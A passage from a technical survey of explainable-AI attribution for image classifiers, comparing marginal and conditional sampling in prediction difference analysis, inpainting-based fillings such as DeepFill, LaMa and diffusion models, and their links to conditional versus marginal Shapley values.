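The weak constraint affects the scores of small, distinctive parts. If a window covers a dog's eye, the rim may contain only fur, and the Gaussian sampler will fill the gap with blotches of roughly that colour. An exact conditional sampler would use the rest of the dog as well and nearly always produce an eye, so replacing the original would change the prediction much less. A high score for the eye in a Gaussian map is therefore partly due to how little of the image the sampler conditions on.

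### A worked example with two pixels

The effect of the two samplers on a score is easiest to see in a two-pixel image. Suppose that each pixel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the data set, and that their correlation is 0.95. One pixel is missing, and the other has the value +1. The unit under study has the same value as the missing pixel.

Marginal sampling replaces the missing pixel with values that average 0, whatever the neighbour's value. For conditional sampling, the matrices in the formulas are single numbers here. The conditional mean is 0 + 0.95 × (1 − 0) = 0.95, and the conditional variance is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, so the standard deviation is 0.31. The score is the activation difference, so it equals the pixel's original value minus the average replacement.

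| Original value of the pixel | Score with marginal sampling | Score with conditional sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +1 | +0.05 |
| 0.8 | +0.8 | −0.15 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.95 |

In the top row, the pixel has almost exactly the value that its neighbour suggests. Conditional sampling therefore gives it a score near zero, even though the unit depends only on this pixel. In the bottom row, the pixel is dark where a bright one was likely, and its score nearly doubles in size.

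The middle row is the most confusing for a reader of the map because the two samplers give the pixel opposite signs. A pixel of 0.8 is well above the overall mean, so marginal sampling scores it as evidence for the unit. It is also slightly darker than expected next to a neighbour of +1, so conditional sampling scores it as evidence against the unit. Both signs are correct because the two scores compare the pixel with different baselines. A map's signs are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which sampler produced it.

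The standard deviation does not appear in the table because the unit is linear, but it determines the noise in an estimate. With ten samples, the average replacement typically differs from its true value by 0.32 under marginal sampling and by 0.10 under conditional sampling. Even the smaller error is twice the score of +0.05 in the top row.

For other units, the spread of the replacements matters in its own right. One example is a unit that measures contrast, the absolute difference between the two pixels. When both pixels are +1, the contrast is 0. If the pixels follow a normal distribution, replacement raises the contrast to an average of 0.25 with conditional sampling, which is also the average between neighbours in the unaltered data, and to 1.17 with marginal sampling. Marginal sampling therefore exposes the unit to edges that are, on average, more than four times as strong as those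 in ordinary images.

### The argument for conditional sampling

Zintgraf and colleagues call the marginal distribution a very crude approximation for images, since a pixel depends heavily on the pixels around it. The resulting error in the average probability can be large. In the earlier example of a gap that held either a dog's face or a cushion, the average probability of "pomeranian" was 0.69. If only one photograph in a hundred has a dog's face at that position, and the classifier gives 0.9 with the face and 0.2 with anything else, marginal sampling gives an average of 0.207. The weight of evidence for the face then rises from 2.0 bits to 5.1, because the samples rarely contain the content that the rest of the picture makes most likely.

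Blücher and colleagues make the same point more strictly, arguing that the average can be interpreted as the probability of the class given the remaining pixels only if the replacements come from a conditional distribution.

They also note that marginal samplers inevitably produce off-distribution inputs. A square of brick wall in the sky has a sharp border on all four sides, and an image network may well respond to that border. Conditional sampling should produce fewer such inputs, so that less of the score comes from the network's response to a strange image. The Gaussian sampler only partly achieves this, because it matches the colours at the border but can still get the texture inside wrong.

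According to Zintgraf and colleagues, a pixel scores high under conditional sampling only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours. Pixels that are easy to predict are redundant, and conditional sampling gives them less weight than marginal sampling does. They consider this an advantage. A critic could answer that how predictable a pixel is depends on the photographs and not on the network.

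The second condition is not quite accurate as stated. In the two-pixel example, a pixel whose actual and predicted values were both exactly 0.95 would score 0, however weak the correlation. For a linear unit, the score depends on whether this particular pixel differs from its predicted value, not on whether such pixels are hard to predict in general. The two usually go together because pixels that are hard to predict differ more from their predicted values on average. For a nonlinear output such as a class probability, unpredictability can also matter by itself. For example, if the network is already almost certain, nearly any change to the patch can only lower the probability, and a wider range of replacements will include more damaging ones.

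Their account may also explain why the highest scores for single pixels in the 2016 version were mostly on object outlines. A linear prediction from neighbouring pixels works well inside a uniform region but often fails at an outline, where the colour changes abruptly. AlexNet may also be more sensitive to outlines, and the maps cannot be used to separate these two causes.

### The side-by-side maps

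As evidence, Zintgraf and colleagues (2017) show maps from both samplers side by side for two photographs, one of an ostrich and one of a saxophone, which GoogLeNet classified correctly. They used their usual settings and judged the conditional maps to be more refined, with scores concentrated more around the object. In the saxophone picture, marginal sampling also gave high scores to pixels that are very easy to predict from their neighbours.

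The 2016 version compares the samplers on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, with 20 samples per window and photographs that include a cat and a penguin. Zintgraf and colleagues concluded that conditional sampling generally gives sharper results, and in both versions they used only conditional sampling from that point on. In the 2017 paper, they add that they saw the same tendency throughout their experiments.

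All of these comparisons were made by eye. They did not run a deletion test or a localisation test on the two sets of maps, or count how often the conditional map looked better. They chose the pictures in the main text from a small set to show a range of behaviour, and considered them fairly representative. An appendix to the 2017 paper contains maps for 34 randomly chosen photographs, but it compares conditional sampling with a gradient method and omits marginal sampling.

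The pictures show that changing the sampler visibly changes the map for the same network and photograph. They also agree with the prediction that redundant pixels get lower scores. They are much weaker evidence that the conditional maps describe the network better. A patch of smooth background is easy to predict from the pixels around it, so conditional replacements change it less than pieces of other photographs would. Its scores will then tend to shrink for almost any network, and the map will look more concentrated around the object. One cannot tell from the pictures whether the marginal scores in the background were errors or real sensitivity to those pixels.

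The two samplers also differ in more than conditioning. The marginal sampler fills the gap with real photographic texture and uses the gap's position, while the conditional sampler fills it with Gaussian blotches and does not use the position. A cleaner experiment would use the same Gaussian model for both, drawing the missing values once conditioned on the rim and once without the rim, with mean μₘ and covariance Σₘₘ. Any difference between the maps would then come from the conditioning alone. Zintgraf and colleagues always used copied patches for marginal sampling, so they did not make this comparison.

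### Later comparisons

Later work on prediction difference analysis has not settled the question for photographs. Blücher and colleagues present results for both kinds of sampler, but only to give a qualitative impression of the difference, and they leave a detailed comparison to future work. Zhou and Kainz used marginal sampling for the handwritten digits of MNIST because they considered the pixels in these images only weakly dependent on each other. This is debatable, since a pixel inside a pen stroke usually has bright neighbours. Blücher and colleagues used a conditional sampler for their main results on the same digits.

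Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, come closest to a numerical test. They ran the deletion test on 5,000 random ImageNet photographs with VGG19, a slightly deeper version of VGG16. They compared maps from six ways of filling in the missing pixels: the conditional Gaussian, a neural network that samples the pixels from their surroundings, an inpainting network that always fills a given gap the same way, the average colour of the patch, random noise and black. The class probability fell fastest with the neural sampler's maps and slightly more slowly with the inpainting network's. The neural sampler came first whether the test replaced the deleted pixels with grey or filled them in with the inpainting network.

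This is evidence that a better conditional sampler improves on the Gaussian one, at least on the deletion test. It doesn't show whether conditional sampling improves on marginal sampling, because none of the six fillings consisted of patches from other photographs. The deletion test also needs its own filling for the pixels it removes, and Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) stress in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* that such fillings vary widely, from a simple mean to inpainting.

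Yi and colleagues also give an example in which the Gaussian sampler fails at its purpose. VGG19 gave a photograph of a bird a probability of 0.44 for "ptarmigan", a kind of grouse. The probability fell to 0.16 when they filled a piece of the background with Gaussian samples, and to 0.19 when they filled part of the bird instead. In weight of evidence, the background would score 2.0 bits and the bird 1.7. Yi and colleagues attribute the drop for the background to the unnatural filling, since the neural sampler left the prediction almost unchanged there. This is only one photograph, but it shows that sampling conditionally on the rim does not by itself keep the altered image close to the training images.

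The most direct numerical comparison of the two kinds of sampling uses tables of data instead of images. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) compares marginal sampling with a simple conditional sampler, which takes replacement values from the 20, 50 or 200 rows most similar in the two features that correlate most with the one under study. Changing the sampler moderately altered the ranking of the features. On Californian housing data, one measure of agreement between the two samplers rose from 0.47 with 20 similar rows to 0.58 with 200. This rise is expected, because taking values from all the rows would be marginal sampling.

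In a synthetic test with correlated features and a known answer, marginal sampling identified the true pair of features more accurately than conditional sampling. The paper therefore keeps marginal sampling as its default and recommends reporting both results when features are strongly correlated. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are also strongly correlated, but the test used a table with a few columns, which is much easier for either sampler than a patch with 300 missing values.

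## Inpainting models as conditional samplers

The Gaussian sampler conditions only on a strip of pixels around the gap, so it cannot use one eye of a dog to fill in the other. Zintgraf and colleagues expected a better generative model to lower the scores of predictable pixels further, because it could predict more of them. Inpainting models are the natural candidates because they take the whole image as input and can fill masked regions of any shape with content that fits the rest.

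An inpainting model can be an adversarial network, which learns to produce fillings that a second network cannot distinguish from real photographs; a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs a complete image from it; or a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Unlike the Gaussian, whose conditional distribution the user can write down, an inpainting model gives the user only fillings, so the user has to assume that each kind of filling appears as often as it would under the true conditional distribution.

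### Searching for a region

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) replaced the sliding window with a search for the most important region. Its method, FIDO, gives every pixel a probability of belonging to this region. The paper calls these probabilities dropout rates, after a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, and uses them as the attribution map.

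The search can follow either of two objectives. Under the *deletion objective*, it looks for a small region whose replacement lowers the log odds of the class as far as possible. It minimises

log odds with the region replaced + λ × size of the region

Under the *preservation objective*, the program keeps the region and replaces everything else, and it looks for a small region that keeps the log odds high. It minimises

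−(log odds with everything else replaced) + λ × size of the region

The constant λ is the penalty for each pixel in the region. With λ = 0.001, adding a pixel is worthwhile only if it improves the log odds by more than 0.001.

1. Set all the probabilities to 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of random regions, deciding separately for each pixel according to its probability.
3. For each region, fill the missing pixels with the inpainting model, run the classifier and compute the objective.
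4. Adjust the probabilities using the gradient of the objective, and go back to step 2.

The map is finished after 300 batches, which take about a minute on one graphics card. Chang and colleagues keep it smooth by adjusting a grid of 56 by 56 probabilities and enlarging it to the size of the image. Step 4 requires access to the classifier's gradients, whereas prediction difference analysis does not.

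The random regions consist of scattered pixels, so the search can find parts that matter only in combination, such as a dog's two eyes, which a small sliding window never removes together. However, the values in a FIDO map are probabilities between 0 and 1, so they cannot mark evidence against a class, and they are not amounts of evidence in bits.

Chang and colleagues saw more artefacts with the deletion objective than with the preservation objective, so they used the preservation objective for their main experiments. Raising the probability of any of ImageNet's 999 other classes lowers that of the class under study, so a search using the deletion objective can succeed by confusing the classifier without removing anything important. The preservation objective requires keeping one particular class probable, which is less likely to happen by accident.

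### Small regions and large boxes

Chang and colleagues compared six fillings: the average colour of the training images, a blurred copy, random colours, the average of the surrounding 15 by 15 pixels, a variational autoencoder, and DeepFill, an adversarial network that they call CA-GAN. They measured what share of the selected region (the pixels with a probability above 0.5) lay outside the box around the labelled object in 1,971 ImageNet photographs. This share was smallest with DeepFill.

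In a second test, they took 1,533 photographs that the network had classified correctly, replaced pixels in order of their scores and counted how many replacements it took to lower the log odds by a given percentage. FIDO with DeepFill again needed the fewest. They concede that this version may be better adapted to the test, which also used DeepFill to fill in the pixels. But the maps made with the autoencoder and the local average, which didn't have that advantage, also beat those made with blur, random colours and the average colour.

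The local average fills the region with a smooth patch of roughly the right colour, not realistic content. Given its result, some of the benefit may come from just matching the surroundings, which the Gaussian sampler also does.

A stricter localisation test gave a very different ranking. Chang and colleagues drew the smallest box around each selected region and counted an error unless the overlap between this box and the labelled box was more than half the area the two covered together. On 50,000 photographs, the error rate was 57.0 per cent with DeepFill and 46.7 per cent with the local average. Using the same box for every photograph, covering the central half of the image, gave an error rate of 46.9 per cent.

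The two localisation results are compatible because a region containing only a bird's head lies entirely inside the labelled box but covers little of it. Chang and colleagues did not expect their maps to fill the boxes. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, the map also selected parts of the surrounding net, which the classifier may well use.

The preferred measure in "Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation" is the *saliency metric*, which crops the image to the box around the selected region, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier on it. The score is the logarithm of the crop's share of the image (counted as at least 5 per cent) minus the logarithm of the class probability, so lower is better. On 1,000 photographs, an earlier method that learns a single mask and blurs the pixels scored 1.097. FIDO scored 0.763 with blurring and −0.092 with the inpainter DeepFill,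 so most of the improvement came from the inpainter and the rest from FIDO's search.

### The same methods with and without an inpainter

Another way to judge an inpainter is to add it to existing attribution methods. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) does this with three. The first slides a grey patch of 29 by 29 pixels across the image, three pixels at a time. The second is LIME, which here greys out random sets of superpixels. The third learns a mask by growing a blurred region, two cells of a 28 by 28 grid at a time, until the class probability falls to chance level.

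The experiments used 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes, with a ResNet-50 classifier and a DeepFill model for each collection. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as the test removes pixels, so a lower score is better.

| Method | Deletion score, ImageNet | Deletion score, Places365 | Localisation error, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
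| Grey sliding patch | 0.1996 | 0.2560 | 41.9% |
| Sliding patch with DeepFill | 0.1769 | 0.1944 | 38.95% |
| LIME | 0.1355 | 0.1919 | 28.05% |
| LIME with DeepFill | 0.1171 | 0.1582 | 26.55% |
| Learned mask with blur | 0.1530 | 0.1980 | 24.4% |
| Learned mask with DeepFill | 0.1311 | 0.1871 | 24.03% |
| FIDO with DeepFill | 0.1638 | 0.1987 | 27.9% |
| Random map | 0.2083 | 0.2151 | – |

The inpainter improved every deletion score, by 5.5 to 24 per cent. The deletion test sets pixels to zero, the same grey filling that the sliding patch and LIME use without the inpainter, so it should, if anything, have favoured those two methods without the inpainter. The grey sliding patch did hardly better than random scores on ImageNet and worse than random scores on Places365.

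The localisation errors are less impressive. Even with DeepFill, the sliding patch did not clearly improve on drawing the box around the whole image, which gives an error of 39.7 or 38.56 per cent (Agarwal and Nguyen report both figures). For the learned mask, the inpainter reduced the error by 0.37 percentage points, or about seven photographs out of 2,000. Redesigning the mask method had a much larger effect, reducing the error from 29.35 to 24.4 per cent before any inpainter was added. In preliminary trials, adding an inpainter to the original design had not made its maps more accurate.

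Agarwal and Nguyen also examined why inpainting improved the sliding-patch method. They measured how much the class probability changed when a patch of 53 by 53 pixels lay outside the object's bounding box, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average change was 0.09 when the patch was grey and 0.04 when DeepFill filled it. Some of this change may reflect real use of the background, but the grey patch probably adds a disturbance that appears in the map as a broad halo around the object.

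### What remains after the bird has gone

A filling should also remove the evidence in the region it replaces. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and tested whether another classifier, Inception-v3, could still identify the bird. Inception-v3 had correctly classified 92.3 per cent of the intact photographs.

| Filling | Bird still named correctly |
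| --- | --- |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| DeepFill | 8.9% |
| Noise | 4.4% |

Blurring clearly leaves too much of the bird visible. A grey hole still has the bird's outline, which probably helps the classifier. Noise removed the most evidence, but low accuracy can also mean that the classifier no longer recognises anything, so low accuracy alone is not enough to conclude that noise is the best filling.

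The lowest possible accuracy is not the right target for a conditional sampler. ImageNet photographs usually show a central object, and a branch in front of blurred leaves is a good sign of a bird, so an exact sampler would often paint a bird into the hole, sometimes one of the right species. DeepFill mostly painted background. That suits someone who wants to see the scene without the bird, but the averaging formula has a different purpose, which is to measure what the remaining pixels indicate about the class.

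### Filling in the object or the background

The preservation objective is much harder for an inpainter, because the program keeps a small region and fills in everything else. Agarwal and Nguyen argue that DeepFill did not learn to do this. They gave it 50 photographs of birds with the background missing, and it pasted feathers and beaks into the new background. When they removed the birds instead, the results looked realistic. They therefore recommend the deletion objective.

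The pasted feathers are a particular problem for FIDO. If the inpainter copies features of the bird into the background, the copies can keep the class probability high, so the search may shrink the region further than the original pixels would justify. This could partly explain why FIDO's regions are so small.

Agarwal and Nguyen take their better scores to confirm that the deletion objective is more suitable. But their learned mask beat FIDO on both tests even with plain blurring, so other differences between the methods must account for much of the gap. The comparison also depends on the threshold. After choosing the threshold that worked best on separate photographs, they measured a localisation error of 27.9 per cent for FIDO, half what Chang and colleagues had found. Both objectives have a weakness, since deletion lets the search exploit the classifier and preservation requires the inpainter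 to generate most of the image.

### When the missing part comes back

A good inpainter may redraw the removed part. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, combined LIME with LaMa, a newer inpainting network, and masked three rose hips in a photograph. The superpixels did not quite cover the fruit, so LaMa reconstructed the rose hips from the slivers left at the edges, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. An attribution map based on such fillings would hide the importance of the rose hips.

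One remedy is to expand every mask by a few pixels. With eight extra pixels, the rose hips disappeared and confidence dropped sharply. The saliency metric on 100 photographs was best with three extra pixels, averaging −1.816, compared with −1.766 without expansion and −1.692 with eight. A wider mask also removes parts of neighbouring superpixels, so their scores begin to mix.

The mask left red slivers of the rose hips visible, and given those slivers, rose hips are the most likely content of the gap, so a conditional sampler should redraw them. A low score then correctly indicates that the removed pixels added little to what was still visible. It does not show whether the classifier relies on the rose hips as objects, because the mask removed only part of them.

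Lindl and colleagues also measured how realistic the altered images were, using the Fréchet inception distance. This compares the hidden activations of Inception-v3 on real and altered images, and is lower when the two sets are more alike. It was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for LIME's usual flat colours and 56.5 for DeepFill. By this measure, DeepFill's images were less realistic than those filled with flat colours, perhaps because LIME removes many scattered regions at once. Yet DeepFill had improved LIME's maps in Agarwal and Nguyen's deletion test, so less realistic fillings can still produce better maps.

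The two papers disagree about whether inpainting makes LIME more stable. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME with five different sets of random samples and found that its maps agreed better with one another when an inpainter replaced the grey fill. The classifier had assigned about a fifth of LIME's greyed images to just three classes, one of them "jigsaw puzzle". Lindl and colleagues ran ten repetitions per photograph and found that inpainting reduced agreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the rankings of the top ten superpixels was 0.889 for plain LIME, 0.852 with LaMa and 0.723 with DeepFill.

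One possible reason is that Lindl and colleagues filled each superpixel with its own average colour, which disturbs an image less than uniform grey does. They also suggest that the way an inpainter fills one superpixel depends on what else is missing. Agarwal and Nguyen had themselves found plain LIME more stable on many photographs of birds and medium-sized objects.

### New evidence in the filling

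An inpainter can also add evidence that was not in the photograph. Blücher and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that natural-looking content always resembles some class, so the altered image is biased towards whatever the inpainter paints. Suppose a two-class classifier gives "dog" a logit of 3 and "duck" a logit of 0, so the probability of "dog" is 0.95. If the inpainter paints a duck beside the dog and raises the "duck" logit to 4, the probability of "dog" falls to 0.27 although its logit has not changed. Scoring the logit instead of the probability avoids this problem. Averaging over many fillings reduces it, since they will not all contain ducks, but each filling adds computation.

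In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues edited drone photographs of harbour seals with Stable Diffusion, a text-prompted diffusion model. When they replaced the seals with ice or water, the seal detector found no seals in 36 of 44 photographs. When they tried to replace the seals with boats, Stable Diffusion produced a plausible boat in only 20 of the 44 photographs, and the detector reported a seal in 10 of those.

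Aghakishiyeva and colleagues suspect that the detector confuses the outlines and textures of boats with those of seals. But a model that paints a boat into a seal-shaped hole could also have given the boat a seal's outline. In one case, the detector found nothing in one replacement but found a seal in a similar-looking one, with a confidence of 0.45. It only accepted detections above 0.40, so the difference in confidence may have been small. They used the same random seed throughout, so their results do not show how much the outcomes vary from one filling to the next.

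What an inpainter fills in also depends on its training data. Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill models trained on the same datasets as the classifiers. LaMa was trained on scenes and celebrity faces, so it may be better at continuing a background than at generating the animals and tools common in ImageNet. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to test attribution maps, but only on classes the model can draw, because it fails on some fine-grained ones. The test also fills at most half of the image, because with larger holes the model often just adds another object.

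Some methods introduce the bias deliberately. *IBO* (2024) tests explanations of cancer classifiers by replacing tumour regions with tissue generated by a diffusion model trained only on non-cancerous samples. The score therefore no longer follows the averaging formula, under which some of the fillings would also contain cancer. It instead measures the contrast between the original tissue and healthy tissue, which is probably what a pathologist wants to know.

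### One filling or an average

The averaging formula requires many different fillings, but DeepFill and LaMa return the same one every time they are run on a given image and mask. In the earlier example, the gap holds a dog's face with a probability of 70 per cent and otherwise a cushion, and averaging over both gave the face a weight of evidence of 2.0 bits. An inpainter that always paints the likelier content produces the face and a score of 0 bits, while one that tends to fill gaps with background produces the cushion and a score of 5.2 bits.

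Blücher and colleagues object to methods that use one filling per patch, which they call one-sample approximations. That term may understate the problem. The noise in random draws cancels out over many draws, but an inpainter that always chooses the most typical content makes the same error every time. Random sampling also needs enough draws. In a synthetic test with four features, Blücher and colleagues recovered the general trend of the scores with 5 samples, but needed more to resolve a split caused by an interaction between two features.

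Agarwal and Nguyen's sliding patch is fully exposed to this problem because it assigns each result to the pixel at the patch's centre and does not average over overlapping patches. FIDO is less exposed because it generates a new filling for every random region and searches over hundreds of batches. Yet Chang and colleagues found that their autoencoder worked better with its average prediction than with random samples. This result does not match the theory, perhaps because a random sample from a weak model adds more noise than useful variety.

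Blücher and colleagues describe a way to get varied fillings from an autoencoder and test it on handwritten digits. The method passes the image through the autoencoder, puts the known pixels back and repeats. After enough rounds, the filling is approximately a random draw from the conditional distribution the autoencoder has learned.

### Diffusion models and their cost

Diffusion models start from random noise, so each run can produce a different filling. Blücher and colleagues (2024) compared a diffusion model with four fillings that need less computation: the average colour, patches from training images, a colour drawn from the photograph, and a classical algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels into the gap. They removed increasing numbers of random superpixels and tracked the probability of the original class. For two ResNet-50 networks, the probability stayed highest with the diffusion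 model. It fell steeply with patches from training images, which are marginal samples.

This is a direct comparison of marginal and conditional filling on photographs, but it concerns predictions rather than attribution maps. A high probability is also ambiguous, because the filling may either leave the network undisturbed or restore the removed evidence.

Blücher and colleagues addressed this with a vision transformer that can drop the missing patches, so nothing is added or restored. The transformer responded to diffusion fillings much as it did to dropped patches, and even its hidden activations were similar. This result surprised them, and it is the best evidence so far that diffusion fillings can stand in for missing pixels. However, the test removed random superpixels, and a diffusion model might restore a single removed eye more easily.

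The diffusion model and the classical program did better when the removed area consisted of many small superpixels, while the plain colours and the training patches did better with a few large ones. The diffusion model had more difficulty with superpixels that follow the outlines of objects, so the small square windows of prediction difference analysis suit it fairly well.

The main obstacle is computing time. According to Aghakishiyeva and colleagues, Stable Diffusion can take five days to produce 50,000 images on an A100 graphics card, though they expect newer models to be faster by orders of magnitude. At Stable Diffusion's rate of 8.6 seconds per image, ten fillings for each of 46,225 window positions would take 46 days per map, and ten for each of 200 superpixels would take nearly five hours.

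LaMa is already fast. In Lindl and colleagues' experiments, a LIME map took 12.1 seconds with LaMa and 4.4 seconds without it. LIME typically needs about 1,000 altered images, so each filling took roughly 8 milliseconds. But LaMa produces only one filling per gap. Blücher and colleagues used their diffusion model to test attribution methods, but for their own maps they used only the four fillings that need less computation.

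### Changing the network instead of the filling

If the problem is that networks respond badly to unnatural images, they can also be trained to handle such images, as Jain and colleagues did with blacked-out patches. Blücher and colleagues mention this option but note that it requires a lot of extra computation.

Some networks acquire this tolerance without anyone intending it. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks, one standard and one trained with a newer procedure that alters the training images in elaborate ways. When they covered superpixels with the average colour, the standard network soon lost confidence in the original class. The newer one still predicted it confidently even when much of the photograph was covered, apparently because it had learned to ignore uniform patches.

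The altered photographs would have looked equally unnatural to a person in both cases, so how realistic a filling looks is a poor guide to whether a particular network can handle it. For a network of the second kind, a plain colour may be good enough and an inpainter not worth the extra computation. A user can check by replacing random patches with each candidate filling and comparing how quickly the network's prediction degrades.

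## What each kind of sampling says about correlated pixels

Correlated pixels get different scores depending on whether replacement pixels are drawn from the conditional or the marginal distribution. Researchers disagree about which scores are right, and even a perfect conditional sampler would not settle the question. The debate has mostly been about Shapley values, a related way of scoring features, and about tabular data. Many of the arguments also apply to prediction difference analysis, but the best-known objection to conditional sampling does not.

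### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. For a network, the members are features, such as pixels or patches, and the earnings are the value of a unit. Imagine revealing the features one at a time in a random order and recording how much the unit's expected value changes as each one appears. A feature's *Shapley value* is its average change over all possible orders. For feature i out of n features,

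φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over all sets of features that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The *value function* v(S) is the average value of the unit when only the features in S are visible.

The sampler enters through the value function:

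- with marginal sampling, v(S) = Σ p(hidden) × f(visible, hidden)
- with conditional sampling, v(S) = Σ p(hidden | visible) × f(visible, hidden)

The sums run over all possible contents of the hidden features, and f is the unit's value. With either sampler, the scores of all the features add up to the unit's value on the intact image minus its average over the data set.

The two versions are easy to confuse. Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that KernelSHAP, a widely used program for estimating Shapley values, is defined using the conditional distribution but samples from the marginal one.

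The activation difference in prediction difference analysis is a single term of the Shapley sum, as Blücher and colleagues note for conditional sampling. In this term, every other feature is already visible. For an image divided into 200 superpixels, computing only this term takes 200 averages, one for each superpixel removed. The full Shapley values depend on about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ sets of superpixels, so a program can only estimate them from a small selection of those sets.

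### Two identical pixels

Suppose a unit's value equals the value of pixel x₁, and another pixel, x₂, always has the same value as x₁. Both pixels have a mean of 0 over the data set and a value of 1 in the image under study. This is the earlier two-pixel example with a correlation of 1 instead of 0.95.

| Visible pixels | v with marginal sampling | v with conditional sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
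| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The samplers differ only when x₁ is hidden and x₂ is visible. The conditional sampler then always sets x₁ to 1, because x₂ is 1, while the marginal sampler draws values for x₁ that average 0.

The score for removing x₁ alone is v(both) − v(x₂ only), which is 1 with marginal sampling and 0 with conditional sampling. The Shapley value averages this score with the amount x₁ adds when it is added first. With conditional sampling, x₁ adds 1 if it is first and 0 if it is second, so its Shapley value is ½, and so is that of x₂ by the same calculation.

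| Scores of (x₁, x₂) | Marginal sampling | Conditional sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing one pixel at a time | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Shapley values | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |

Conditional Shapley values give ½ to x₂, a pixel that the unit ignores, only because they include the case in which x₁ is hidden and x₂ helps to predict it. Critics of conditional sampling usually object to this credit. Their objection does not apply to prediction difference analysis when a user removes one pixel at a time. All the other pixels then keep their original values, so the unit's value stays the same whatever the sampler puts in place of x₂. The ignored pixel therefore scores zero with either sampler, even with a single sample from a poor inpainting model.

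Conditional sampling has the opposite problem there, since x₁ also scores 0 although it alone determines the output. Saturation, in which the network uses more evidence than its output requires, can produce such zeros with either sampler. The problem remains when the correlation is less than perfect. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives a formula for the conditional Shapley values of a linear model with two correlated features. With the earlier correlation of 0.95, the formula gives 0.525 for x₁ and 0.475 for x₂. Removing one pixel at a time gives 0.05 and 0, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that neither pixel matters.

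The disagreement is easier to see with three units that compute x₁, x₂ and their average. All three give the same output on every image in the data set. Marginal sampling gives them scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) respectively. Conditional sampling gives all three the same scores, (½, ½) for Shapley values and (0, 0) for removing one pixel at a time. People who want to know how a network computes its output need to tell these units apart, but the difference may not matter to those who care only about its behaviour on real photographs.

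The sliding window changes these scores again. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are next to each other, well inside the image, and independent of all the other pixels. With the usual window of 10 by 10 pixels, each pixel is in 100 windows, 90 of which contain both. Removing both scores 1 with either sampler, because no visible pixel helps to predict x₁. Averaging over each pixel's windows gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0.9 with marginal sampling, and gives both 0.9 with conditional sampling.

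The window makes up for most of what conditional sampling missed, but its blurring also gives credit to the ignored pixel. Unlike the credit in conditional Shapley values, this credit does not depend on correlation and extends at most nine pixels in any direction. If x₁ and x₂ are further apart, no window contains both, and the scores return to (1, 0) with marginal sampling and (0, 0) with conditional sampling.

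### Whether an ignored feature deserves credit

Kumar and colleagues call the argument over features like x₂ the *indirect influence* debate. One side, which they trace to Adler and colleagues (2018), holds that a feature matters if it carries information about the features the model uses. This view is useful for finding proxies. For example, a lending model may not use race but may use an address that largely reveals it. A conditional Shapley value for race would show this connection, while a marginal one would be zero. The other side, which includes Merrick and Taly (2019), finds it paradoxical to credit a feature that cannot change the output.

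Chen and colleagues describe a real model that predicted people's risk of death without using their body mass index. The conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which influence the prediction. This result might teach a doctor something about mortality, but it would mislead a programmer looking for errors in the model.

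Finding proxies is less useful for images. An auditor can add race to a table as a column that the model does not receive, but an image network already receives every pixel of a photograph. If a bird classifier relies only on the beak, conditional Shapley values will give some credit to the feet, because feet help predict what the beak looks like. Most people reading the attribution map would conclude that the network uses the feet.

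Frye and colleagues argued for conditional sampling in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (2020). The *data manifold* is the part of the input space that realistic inputs occupy, a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrays. Enouen and Liu (2025) write in *INSTASHAP* that this work showed that marginal sampling puts too much weight on the formula a model computes and too little on the statistical structure of its data. Enouen and Liu analyze only conditional Shapley values.

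Frye and colleagues also proposed two ways of estimating conditional Shapley values, which Chen and colleagues consider the most promising of those they reviewed. One trains a generative model to fill in any set of hidden features. The other trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the original network's output when some features are hidden. The surrogate needs only one run per set of features, and Chen and colleagues report that it has been more accurate in practice, though its errors carry over into the attribution map. Training the surrogate resembles training a network on partly blacked-out images, except that the targets are the original network's outputs instead of the labels.

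*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), by Hugh Chen and others, suggests choosing the sampler according to the question. As Rozenfeld summarises it, marginal sampling is suited to explaining the model and conditional sampling to exploring relationships in the data. The later survey by Chen and colleagues gives much the same advice. This is good advice for Shapley values, but it fits prediction difference analysis less well. There, conditional sampling measures how much a pixel adds to what the rest of the image already shows, so x₂ scores 0 even though it carries information about the output.

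### Sampling as an intervention

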